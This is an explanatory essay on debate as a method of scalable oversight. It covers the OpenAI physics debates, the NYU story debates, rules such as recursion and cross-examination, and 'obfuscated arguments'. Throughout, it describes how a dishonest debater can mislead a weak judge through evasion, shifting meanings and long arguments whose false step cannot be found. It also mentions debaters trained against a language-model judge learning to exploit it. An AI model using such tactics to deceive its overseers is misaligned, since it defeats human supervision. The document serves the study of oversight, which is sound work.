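# Human-judged debate experiments as evidence about judging without understanding

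## What these experiments test, and three ways a judge can be right

In a human-judged debate experiment, two debaters who know a subject argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge who does not know the subject decides which answer is correct. The experimenters already know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge finds it. OpenAI ran such debates on physics puzzles in 2019 and 2020, and a group at New York University (NYU) ran them on long stories in 2022 and 2023. In some later studies, language models debated and people judged. The method comes from research on AI safety, where researchers worry that people will have to supervise machines that know more than they do.

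The same difficulty arises with any specialist whose work the client cannot check. *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' account of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, gives the example of a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson, and who therefore has a reason to give lazy or wrong answers that look good. Machine learning has this problem wherever human ratings serve as the reward. *Writeup* mentions a program that learned the wrong behaviour in a three-dimensional simulator because that behaviour looked right in the flat video clip the raters saw. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define as reliable supervision that keeps working once models reach broadly human-level performance.

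### One path through a large argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two equally capable experts debate and letting a layperson judge decide between them. Each debater states an answer, then they take turns making short statements until the judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice takes the lead by pointing out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, but Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge first feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure at each earlier stage and been wrong.

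The debaters in this exchange mention only some of what bears on Alaska and Bali. The complete case for an answer is like a tree. The answer rests on several claims, each of which rests on further claims, down to facts that anyone can check. The tree may be far too large to read, but a debate follows only one path down it. One debater makes a claim, the opponent attacks the part that looks weakest, and the first debater defends that part with smaller claims. The opponent then attacks one of those, and they continue until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. The judge checks only that.

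The judge can learn about the whole tree from one small claim at the bottom because the opponent wanted to win and could have attacked anywhere. If the place the opponent chose is sound, the other places probably are too. This inference is only as good as the opponent, and it depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat that as something to test for each kind of question.

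Their clearest example is counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are in a very large range and how many are in each half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob names that half. They then repeat the process on the half he named. If the range has about a million numbers, twenty halvings leave a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime and whether Alice's sums added up along the way.

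The example is an instance of a theorem, for which Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program. By itself such a program can settle the questions in the class P, those a computer can answer in an amount of time that grows moderately (polynomially) with the length of the question. If an expert may hand the program a proof to check, it reaches the class NP. If two experts may argue in front of it over a moderately growing number of turns, it reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. In symbols, the correct answer to question $q$ is yes exactly when

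$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \ldots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on to the end of the debate, where the judge $H$ says yes. So a weak judge with two perfect debaters can in principle settle questions whose full justification is exponentially longer than the debate. Irving and colleagues say these arguments are only analogies.

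One reason for their caution is that the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob must know at every level which half contains the false count, so someone must have done the counting. In *Debate update*, a later report on OpenAI's human debates, Barnes and Christiano came to regard this assumption as a serious restriction. They write that if the honest side has limited resources, one can essentially trust only the conclusions it has the resources to verify.

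Counting is also an unusually easy case because the total is the sum of its parts. Irving and colleagues note that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate pursues one. They propose letting one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any item in the summary. They say this works perfectly when the items combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they do not know whether it works in general.

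The tree also depends on the hypothesis of factored cognition, which holds that people can build hard judgements out of small ones, each made by somebody who sees only a fragment of the problem. Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, introduces the idea with a thought experiment about which questions you still could not answer in fifteen minutes if you could delegate to up to a hundred fast copies of yourself, each with fifteen minutes and a hundred helpers of its own. Ought (2020) tested a modest version with short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Judgements of the top claim alone were no better than chance at separating true claims from false ones. Pooled judgements of the supporting steps did better than chance over a range of settings, but participants disagreed so much that the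 result was sensitive to how the researchers pooled them. This is some evidence that isolated checks carry information about the whole argument, but the method is too unreliable to support much weight.

### People in place of machines

In 2018 no language model could debate well enough to be worth judging, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked social scientists to run debates with people as the two debaters and the judge. They reasoned that such experiments could test whether laypeople can judge experts without waiting for better models. They guessed that there might be a threshold for judges, where debate helps those above it but makes things worse for those below it, because debaters learn to exploit their biases. This was an intuition, and they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

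Their conditions for an informative experiment are demanding. The experimenters must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. Neither debater should be able to write a complete proof within the length limit, yet the judge must be able to check some facts, since nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that the judge will never see. Debaters should have no "tells", such as a tone of voice or the extra seconds it takes to invent a lie. The experiment should measure whether the *winning* strategy is honest, since honesty might win among debaters picked at random only because none of them had practised lying.

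In the original 2018 proposal, both debaters choose their answers and may both tell the truth. In the experiments, the honest debater receives the correct answer to defend and the dishonest debater receives a wrong one. Irving and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because people may be inclined to tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

Sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed, uses known answers to measure success on questions the judge cannot answer alone. The model sits between non-experts who cannot do the task alone and experts who can. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts only mark the results at the end. Most debate experiments use a looser form in which an answer key replaces the experts. Bowman and colleagues tested the design by letting non-experts question a chatbot about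 exam problems and about stories of some 5,000 words that they had five minutes to look at. The participants beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The researchers excluded one of the five participants in each task because the design requires people who cannot do the task well alone, and those two scored 84% and 89% without help, while the others averaged 57% and 49%.

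That gap comes in two kinds. In an *information gap*, the judge could understand the material but isn't allowed to see it. In a *skill gap*, the judge lacks the concepts or training to understand the material even when shown it. Irving and colleagues picked the information gap for their first tests because they had no machine that could think better than people, so they gave the debaters information the judge lacked. In a small trial, a program acting as judge recognised handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels 59.4% of the time. When two debating programs that saw the whole digit took turns choosing the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The NYU debates also use an information gap, in which the judge can't see a story from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Barnes and colleagues tried hidden texts as well, and turned to physics partly because its concepts are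 unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, which is a skill gap.

Some experiments test judges who lack facts and may also lack the background to weigh them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with no text hidden from the judges. The lay judges were correct 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after.

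The difference matters because showing the judge more of the material closes an information gap but not a skill gap. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the NYU programme, points out that if a debate about a story runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can ignore them and read it. A longer excerpt from a chemistry paper would not give a judge the training needed to evaluate it.

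### Three routes to a correct verdict

A *step check* is a verdict reached by verifying one small claim on which the dispute turns. The 2018 proposal uses this method, which in principle requires very little understanding. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics unfamiliar to the judge, that has narrowed to one inference. The debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the free functor must then be unique. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether somebody could slip a flawed step past such a judge.

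*Weighing the argument* means that the judge understands enough of the material to see why the answer is right. Bowman made this the aim of the NYU programme. A judge there should commit to an answer only after receiving a fully satisfactory reason for it, and should stay at 50–50 when one debater has merely performed better. Bowman acknowledges that this approach fails on questions where the simplest argument for the truth is too complex for any human judge. The 2018 proposal aims at exactly those questions.

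The remaining way to be right is to read *cues*, which are signs that go with the right answer without bearing on its truth, such as evasiveness or a weak style of lying. Irving and Askell describe a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is. The judge sees only rectangles that they draw and, at the end, one pixel from each. The honest player can pin the liar down to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel exposes the lie, and in informal play the honest player mostly wins. But the judge can also ask both players to name as many details of the picture as they can in fifteen seconds. The honest player does this easily, while the liar has to invent details and stumbles. The judge then reaches the same verdict without learning anything about the picture.

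An invented story shows how different these routes are. A country vet named Hollis has to value the cattle of a farmer who has just died. There are forty-two, but in the middle of the story Hollis "wrote thirty-one at the foot of the page and signed it", leaving out eleven calves. The farmer's brother has a claim to half of whatever is on the list. Hollis asks a neighbour what calves are fetching. He visits the farm twice after dark. He refuses a heifer that the widow offers him, burns a letter from the brother, and in the last scene drives past the cattle market without stopping. The story never states his motive, but a reader who finishes it knows that he was keeping the calves for the widow, because he passes up every chance to profit and the order of the scenes shows that he read the brother's letter before he began to count.

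Suppose a judge who has not read the text must answer two questions about it. The first is whether the list has thirty-one or forty-two animals, which one sentence in the text settles. The second is whether Hollis left out the calves to help the widow or to buy them cheaply himself. This is a *holistic question*, meaning that its answer depends on many parts of the text taken together, so no small set of parts settles it.

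A step check is ideal for the question about the number. The honest debater quotes the sentence, and the judge relies on the dishonest debater to produce a corrected list from a later scene if one exists. The same procedure is unreliable for the question about motive. If the debate narrows to whether Hollis asked about the price of calves, the judge verifies that he did and may well convict him. If it narrows to whether he refused the heifer, the judge verifies that and acquits him, although a careful swindler might also have refused. Each check is correct, but the verdict depends on which passage the debaters end up disputing. The summary device does not obviously help. The honest debater can say that Hollis passes up every chance of gain, and the opponent can contest any one instance, but they disagree about what the instances show together, which can't be settled by adding them up.

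A judge can easily settle the number by weighing the evidence, and can settle the motive that way too. For the motive, the judge needs enough excerpts to recognize the pattern, and they must come from both halves of the story and in the right order. A judge who has seen that many has more or less read the story with the debaters as guides, while a judge who has seen too few is guessing from a selection made by two interested parties.

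Cues from the debaters' behavior work just as well on questions where the other routes take more effort or fail. If the dishonest debater stalled whenever the judge asked for detail, the judge would be right about both the number and the motive without any quoted lines, even if the story were in a language the judge could not read.

A question can be hard without requiring holistic understanding. Bowman describes the QuALITY questions as needing "some amount of holistic understanding" and says that people who can only briefly search or skim the story still fail them. Their failure shows that the answers are hard to find, but a single sentence deep in the text may still settle such a question once somebody points it out, as debaters do.

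### What accuracy hides, and what would reveal it

Suppose that out of 100 debates, 60 concern questions like the number and 40 concern questions like the motive. A judge who relies on step checks gets the first 60 right and guesses on the rest, for about 80 correct. A judge who weighs arguments and is right four times in five on either kind also gets 80. So does a judge who understands nothing but watches for stalling, if that identifies the liar four times in five. These figures are invented, but real judges could also reach the same accuracy in these different ways. If all the questions were like the motive, the judge who relies on step checks would fall to 50 and the others would stay at 80. If the dishonest debaters instead practised until they no longer stalled, the judge who watches for stalling would fall to 50.

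Researchers usually compare judges' accuracy after a debate either with a *naive baseline*, their accuracy from the question and answer options alone, or with the same judges' opinions before the debate, as Carro and colleagues do. This guards against crediting the debate with what judges already knew, but it doesn't show how the debate helped them. A rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is compatible with any of the routes.

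The amount of evidence the judge saw is more informative. A judge who decides correctly after one short quotation that bears directly on the question has probably made a step check. If accuracy rises as the judge sees more of the text, weighing is the more likely explanation. If judges do well when the quotations are few or irrelevant, there is reason to suspect that they are relying on cues. Step checks and cues can be hard to tell apart. A judge who catches a debater misstating the name of Hollis's dog has checked a fact, but the dog's name has no bearing on the motive, so the error is only a cue about which debater is right on that question.

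It also helps to know what happens as debaters get better at winning, which is why Irving and Askell insisted on the winning strategy. Practice should make cues less useful, because debaters who want to win will stop doing whatever gives them away. It should do less harm to step checks on questions that one passage settles, because a better honest debater finds the passage sooner and a better liar still can't change the text. The effect on weighing is unclear, because a better liar also selects more misleading excerpts. Even a rise in accuracy needs careful interpretation. In a review of recent work, Carro and colleagues mention a case where training debaters against a weaker language-model judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

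A judge who lacks the skill to follow the subject should fail at weighing the arguments, however much text is shown. Such a judge can check a step only if the debaters reduce the dispute to something as mechanical as the inference about functors, and they may not manage it. In one informal debate on theoretical computer science that Irving and Askell report, the layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Reading cues requires no skill in the subject. So if judges who could not have followed the subject are still accurate, the likely explanations are that the debaters reached a final step the judges could check or that the liar was bad at lying, and one has to read the transcripts to find out which.

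## Narrowing a dispute to one claim: OpenAI's physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried to design a debate that would reliably end in a step check. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving did the main research, and Barnes and Christiano continued it through 2020. The team wanted each verdict to rest on one very small claim. They thought this was more likely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand than asking the judge to compare two large arguments.

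They ran debates, looked for tricks that let the dishonest debater win, changed the rules to block those tricks, and ran more debates. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work, and that it was more like fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models.

### The questions and the judges

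The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles on subjects from mechanics to relativity that need careful thought about concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The level stays the same because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the ice melts into that weight of water.

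Barnes and colleagues preferred such puzzles to hidden texts because of the skill gap. A judge given the ice cube problem has all of it from the start and still finds the concepts confusing. They thought a useful method would have to work despite that confusion.

The experimenters looked for puzzles that smart, attentive judges would often get wrong and debaters would reliably get right. The experimenters also had to understand each problem well enough to tell which claims in a debate were false. They avoided puzzles with a single decisive argument because they were more interested in problems that require combining several strands of reasoning. That makes the physics puzzles a harder test of step checks than questions that one sentence can settle. A puzzle about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed clearly what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a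 compelling explanation of why. Several other puzzles turned out to be underspecified, which the team discovered when they were preparing the dishonest case and noticed that it was fairly reasonable.

The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who read transcripts of finished debates. The team planned to compare their accuracy with two baselines: their answers before reading anything, and their answers after reading a single explanation that might support either the right or the wrong answer. The second baseline is harder to beat. But the workers tended to rush. The team then tried better judges, who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when the judges were very smart and motivated and spent about an hour.

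So the team dropped the statistical comparison and aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team also wanted it to be apparent to everyone involved that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. Neither of the team's write-ups gives a table of accuracies, so there is no way to tell how close any version of the rules came to 90%. The write-ups mostly describe ways for a dishonest debater to win and rules meant to prevent them, which is evidence of how the method can fail but not of how often it works.

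In 2020 the team recruited judges through Positly, another source of online participants, and again found many of them inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. Barnes and Christiano therefore screened candidates, accepting those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one question wrong on a physics quiz much easier than the debate problems. This selects careful readers who don't already know the answers, but the physics condition is loose, since a fairly knowledgeable person who made one slip would pass.

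The team wanted opponents who would try to beat the rules. In August 2020, Barnes posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. She planned to start with a few volunteers and, if they found no fault in the debate mechanism itself, to bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

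### Why free argument failed

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. Dishonest debaters often got away with not answering questions. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, with varying density. The dishonest debater understood the question but pretended not to, asked for clarification, and put a new question to the honest debater. The judge then had to remember which of the two open questions a debater had dodged, and Barnes and colleagues found that judges struggled to keep track of this. The debaters also repeated their most persuasive points in slightly different words instead of narrowing their disagreement.

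Dishonest debaters could also win by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that were each true but, within that breakdown, led to the wrong answer. For example, a debater arguing that the water level falls could say that the trapped air takes up room below the surface, that melting lets the air out, and that water then flows into the space. All of this can be true, but it leaves out that the bubble also held more of the ice above the surface, and the water from that ice exactly makes up the difference. An honest debater who looks for a false claim here won't find one. Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters did worse when they had to attack a compelling dishonest case than when they could build a case of their own.

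Filan asked whether the problem was just that people read badly, and whether a judge smart enough to notice a valid objection would solve it. Barnes thought the problem went deeper. When two physicists argue about something the judge doesn't understand, and each says the other has made a mistake, the judge can't know which alleged mistake to look into. A judge who picks the next topic is therefore guessing. The physicists do know where to look, so the rules have to let the debaters use their knowledge to steer the debate.

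### Recursion on one objection

The team responded with *recursion*, in which a new round of debate focuses on one disputed sub-claim and its outcome decides the whole debate. They also gave both sides the same rules. The debaters write at the same time, and each must make a positive case and can attack the other's. These rules were meant to remove the advantage of going first or last and to stop one side from only attacking.

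Under the 2019 rules, a round starts with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it. Each supports their position with two to four smaller claims. The position and its support together can't exceed 250 characters, which is about forty words. Each debater then writes objections to the other's argument, also within 250 characters. An objection can target a single claim or the way the claims fit together.

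The debater who receives an objection can concede it, which makes it part of their argument, or challenge it as wrong. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. This continues until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches its round limit. The judge then looks at the final round and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection.

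The rules didn't specify who should choose which objection to pursue, so the team took the conservative option and let the dishonest debater choose. In 2020 they considered choosing at random between the two debaters' preferences, but then a dishonest debater could return to the same question every time they got control, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. Barnes and Christiano's solution was to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lose points for several rounds and will regain them by exposing it. A dishonest debater who is attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a mistake. Barnes told Filan that the deduction also protects against draws, which would make the method useless if most debates ended that way. Without it, a losing debater could always steer the debate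 towards a silly question that nobody can win.

Uncertain claims needed another repair. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that something has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever put more probability on what turned out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100 by being overconfident. Barnes and Christiano instead score the debaters by how much evidence the outcome gives for one of them over the other. On average, the honest debater then comes out ahead by

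$$0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.9999} + 0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.0001} \approx 0.086$$

per debate. The honest debater's whole gain comes from the two cases in a hundred where the claim turns out false. That is fine for training a model over a great many debates. It's much less help to a judge with a single debate to decide, since a check of that one claim will usually favour the wrong side slightly.

### Counting the primes up to 20

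Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater says there are nine and, as part of the support, claims that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that only four are, and this disagreement becomes the topic of the next round.

To defend the total of five, the dishonest debater splits the range again, claiming three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two more "between 5 and 10". The word "between" is ambiguous. If it includes 5, the second range contains 5 and 7, so both counts are right, but adding them counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the counts can be added, but the second is wrong because 7 is the only prime left. A debater who can switch meanings can use the first to defend the count of two and the second to defend the addition.

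So before objecting, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and =. The judge doesn't see this exchange unless one of the debaters later quotes it. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater therefore attacks the second count, and the last round is about whether 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 include one prime or two. If the dishonest debater's range had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

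The judge can settle this by looking at only five numbers, none above 10. This is an example of following a single path through a large argument, as Irving and colleagues proposed. The judge still needs a definition that isn't in the disputed claim, but for a range of whole numbers that definition fits in one line.

### The iceberg's displacement

The physics debates had the same problem, with words that are much harder to define precisely. In a version of the ice puzzle with an iceberg floating in a tub, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The debater was making two claims, that the iceberg's displacement increases and that an increase in displacement makes the tub overflow.

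Whether either part is true depends on what "the iceberg" means. Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms and contains a 30-litre air bubble below the waterline. To float, the iceberg has to push aside 90 litres of water, both before and after the air escapes. At first, 60 of those litres are ice and 30 are air. Once the air has gone, the ice sinks until 90 litres of it are underwater.

| What "the iceberg" means | Below the waterline before | Below the waterline after | Does the displacement increase? | Would an increase make a full tub overflow? |
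|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice and the trapped air | 90 litres | 90 litres | No | Yes |
| The ice alone | 60 litres | 90 litres | Yes | No, if it only replaces the air |

Neither reading makes both parts of the argument true. But if the honest debater denies that displacement increases, the dishonest debater can say they meant only the ice. If the honest debater denies that the water spills over, the dishonest debater can say they meant the whole object. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

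Barnes and colleagues list more ways to read the phrase. The displacement due to the ice could be the volume of ice below the surface, or the larger volume that the ice pushes aside through its weight. "Weight" also has two reasonable meanings, because the surrounding air very slightly buoys the iceberg. The displaced substance could even be air. Any of these choices could decide whether a sentence about displacement is correct.

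The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but only in 250 characters and to a judge who finds the physics confusing. The explanation has to connect what the opponent is defending now with what the opponent needed it for earlier. Barnes and colleagues report that this sometimes works but doesn't seem reliable. The judge can't just rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters can't avoid ambiguity in so little space either.

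The puzzles were also sometimes ambiguous, so Barnes and Christiano added a person who knew about as much physics as the judge. This person could tell the debaters what the problem's wording meant, but didn't see the debate or the answer. That stops debates from turning into disputes about the question, but it doesn't settle what debaters mean by their own phrases.

### Questions to an earlier copy

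The team introduced *cross-examination* to resolve ambiguity. Instead of making an argument, a debater may use up to 200 characters to ask about an earlier statement by the opponent. A copy of the opponent, as they were just after making the statement, answers within the same limit. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that now helps the opponent. The debater can ask the question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer they like, so a copy that picks a meaning at random will soon produce a contradiction.

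In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether the displacement includes the air. If the opponent says it's only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step to overflowing, which requires the total displacement to increase. If the opponent says it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the whole thing sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. The opponent may also refuse to answer or reject both options. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater can then rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal as a sign of bad faith. But the judge can use a refusal only as a cue about the debater, not as evidence about the water.

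Barnes told Filan that the idea came mostly from other people. She had wanted debaters to commit in advance to every claim they might need, which is hopeless when an opponent can ask about anything. Christiano mentioned this to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

In theory, the gain is large. A dishonest debater might give a false result for a calculation that takes $2^n$ steps and has intermediate states too long for the judge to read. When the debaters counted primes, the honest debater could find the faulty half because a count is a single number. Here, the dishonest debater can describe the halfway state only vaguely. After another round or so, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many versions of the middle may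 fit the beginning, and exponentially many may fit the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater knows that something is wrong but can't tell which half to attack.

Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask an early copy for any one digit of any state. If the copy answers consistently, its answers form a complete record of the calculation, which must contain a step that doesn't follow from the one before. The debate then narrows to that step, which involves few enough digits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater changes one of the digits to make the step look right, the honest debater can show the judge the copy's earlier answer. Barnes and colleagues say this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems in which the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long.

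The argument for cross-examination relies on the honest debater knowing what the opponent would answer. The team had in mind two copies of one model, each of which knows everything the other knows. Human debaters don't know each other that well and can't be restored to an earlier state, so they had to imitate the rule. If an answer surprised the debater who asked for it, they could go back to the statement in question and replay the debate from there. This takes good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another version, which the team hadn't tried when they published the rules, the opponent's teammate reads the debate only up to the original statement and then answers the question. The team reports that cross-examination seems to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. But debates between people who partly cooperate to make a rule work are weak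 evidence about how it would hold up against an opponent determined to break it.

### Catching a lie

The team also told the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. The judge can therefore accept anything both debaters agree on, and a debater caught in a lie should lose. Barnes and colleagues contrast this with weighing the overall strength of the two arguments, which they consider much harder. A judge who sees one debater give two contradictory answers about what "the iceberg" refers to can identify the liar without knowing why things float.

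In the experiments, the assumption is meant to hold because one debater is assigned to be honest. With trained models it could easily be false, so the team needed a different reason for it. They argue that if the judge prefers an honest debater more than half the time against every possible dishonest strategy, a debater can do no better than to be honest, and debaters who play optimally will be. The argument therefore doesn't depend on what the judge would do if both debaters lied. But it describes where training should end up, and models still have to get there. Barnes and colleagues worry that a judge who rewards only complete honesty wouldn't reward a model for lying a little less, which could make honesty hard to learn.

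The rule also lets a judge decide the debate from a cue, since even an irrelevant lie shows which debater is lying. This works if the other debater is perfectly honest, but an honest expert who misremembers an unimportant detail would lose a debate they deserved to win. The NYU group later chose not to have its judges punish every lie.

If a debate ends with every objection conceded, the judge is also told to assume that they would probably have accepted those objections after a debate about them, and that there was no other obvious objection they would have accepted. The team was fairly sure that these assumptions aren't quite right. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance than 10%, so which objections appear depends partly on how desperate the debaters are.

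Barnes told Filan that a debate transcript needn't be convincing by itself, and that a reader needn't understand from it why the answer is correct. The transcript supports the answer only on the assumption that the claims nobody challenged were true. A judge could therefore be right about the ice cube without knowing why the water level stays the same. The assumption fails if the honest debater can't find the mistake, and by the end of 2020 Barnes and Christiano had come across long arguments whose false step neither debater could identify.

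### The last claim and the argument around it

The judge was supposed to decide based on the final round, but the 2019 rules give the judge the text of every round because the claims in the last one may not make sense without the earlier ones. A claim has to be small for the judge to check it, yet taking it out of a longer argument removes the sentences that established what it meant.

The iceberg problem shows how this can produce a wrong verdict. Suppose the last round is about whether the iceberg's displacement increases, and the dishonest debater now means the displacement of the ice alone. A judge who carefully checks only that claim will find it true, because more of the ice is under water than before. The dishonest debater then wins with the wrong answer, that the tub overflows. To avoid this, the judge has to remember that the original argument needed the total displacement to increase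 and notice that the claim is now only about the ice. But then the judge is following the argument, which recursion was supposed to make unnecessary.

Cross-examination can establish what a term means when one short question is enough. Barnes and colleagues hoped it would also help with concepts that take longer to explain, but they call their argument for this hand-wavy. They considered volume and displacement relatively easy for judges and expected them to have much more trouble with less familiar ideas.

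Arguments made up entirely of true claims are a further difficulty, because they contain no false claim to narrow the debate to. Barnes and Christiano handled them by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given the claims made in that round. If the claims are true but misleading, the honest debater can move the debate to that question and explain why they don't support the conclusion. This could work well for the melting ice. The honest debater can point out that the account of the escaping air left out the ice above the surface, a specific omission that a judge can grasp.

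It is less clear that the rule would work for the question of why the vet Hollis left the calves off his list. The honest debater could move the debate to whether the suspicious facts support theft, but the two sides would still disagree about how the facts look taken together, and another round would repeat the disagreement with different facts. The rule lets the honest debater raise the right question, but the judge still has to answer it by weighing the evidence, with about eighty words from each side per round.

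## Long arguments whose false step nobody can find

Recursion depends on the honest debater knowing which part of the opponent's case is false. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the false step. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know the argument contains a mistake, but the honest debater can only tell the judge that each step has a small chance of being the mistake.

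The team had changed the rules to deal with evasiveness, ambiguity and misleading implications, but OpenAI's series of human debates ended without a fix for long arguments whose false step nobody could find. Several years earlier, Irving and others had pointed out that the best play in a debate might be too hard for real debaters to compute. The team now observed that people arguing about physics in ordinary language could often create such a situation, and that the result was hard to tell apart from honest debate.

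### One false claim among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can build such an argument. The debater starts with the answer they have to defend and picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be substantial enough to support the answer and must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these two claims in the same way.

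Their example from formal logic shows why this works. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement, F. The debater picks a statement A that both sides think is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: A, and A implies F. F follows from these claims, so the judge can't fault the reasoning. But because F is false, exactly one of the claims is false, which is "A implies F" if A is true and A itself otherwise.

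To defend A, the debater picks another even-odds statement, B, and claims that B implies A and that (B implies A) implies A. To defend "A implies F", the debater does the same with a statement C. The argument now ends in four claims, or leaves. One of them is false, and each has a one-in-four chance of being the false one.

| A | The other statement | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
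| True | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |
| False | B is true | B implies A |
| False | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |

The leaves look odd because the debater splits claims in a way that avoids adding extra false ones. If the debater defended A by claiming B and "B implies A", B could be false even when A was true, and the opponent might find that error. Claims of the form "B implies A" can't be false when A is true. So both halves of a true claim are true, and exactly one half of a false claim is false.

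The number of leaves therefore doubles at every level while the number of false leaves stays at one. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and a judge who checks one at random finds the false one less than 0.1% of the time. A judge who checks a hundred finds it about 10% of the time. After one check finds a true leaf, a judge who started at 50–50 between this argument and an honest one with no false leaves should move only to 50.02% in favour of the honest one.

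The opponent can't improve on these odds by choosing where to look, which is what the 2018 proposal relied on.

The honest debater knows that the claims can't all be true, and the 2020 rules let the debater express that by putting A at 50% and, assuming A is true, "A implies F" at 0%. But if the debate then moves to "A implies F", everyone has to take A for granted. If A is false, the dishonest debater now has a false premise to argue from. After many rounds they may have many false premises, which make it easy to defend a false conclusion.

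### Factoring a large number

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit product of two large secret primes, and the debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does, runs a test that can recognise such numbers without finding their factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it doesn't, and claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. This debater chooses X so that both claims seem equally doubtful.

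In the debate about counting primes, the honest debater could count each half of the range. Here, the honest debater can't always tell which half contains a factor. If they always could, they would be able to keep halving the range until they had factored the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. So they can only reply that at least one of the two claims must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can give the same reply to the proof about the test. However far the debaters expand the two arguments, every step of the honest one is correct, and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

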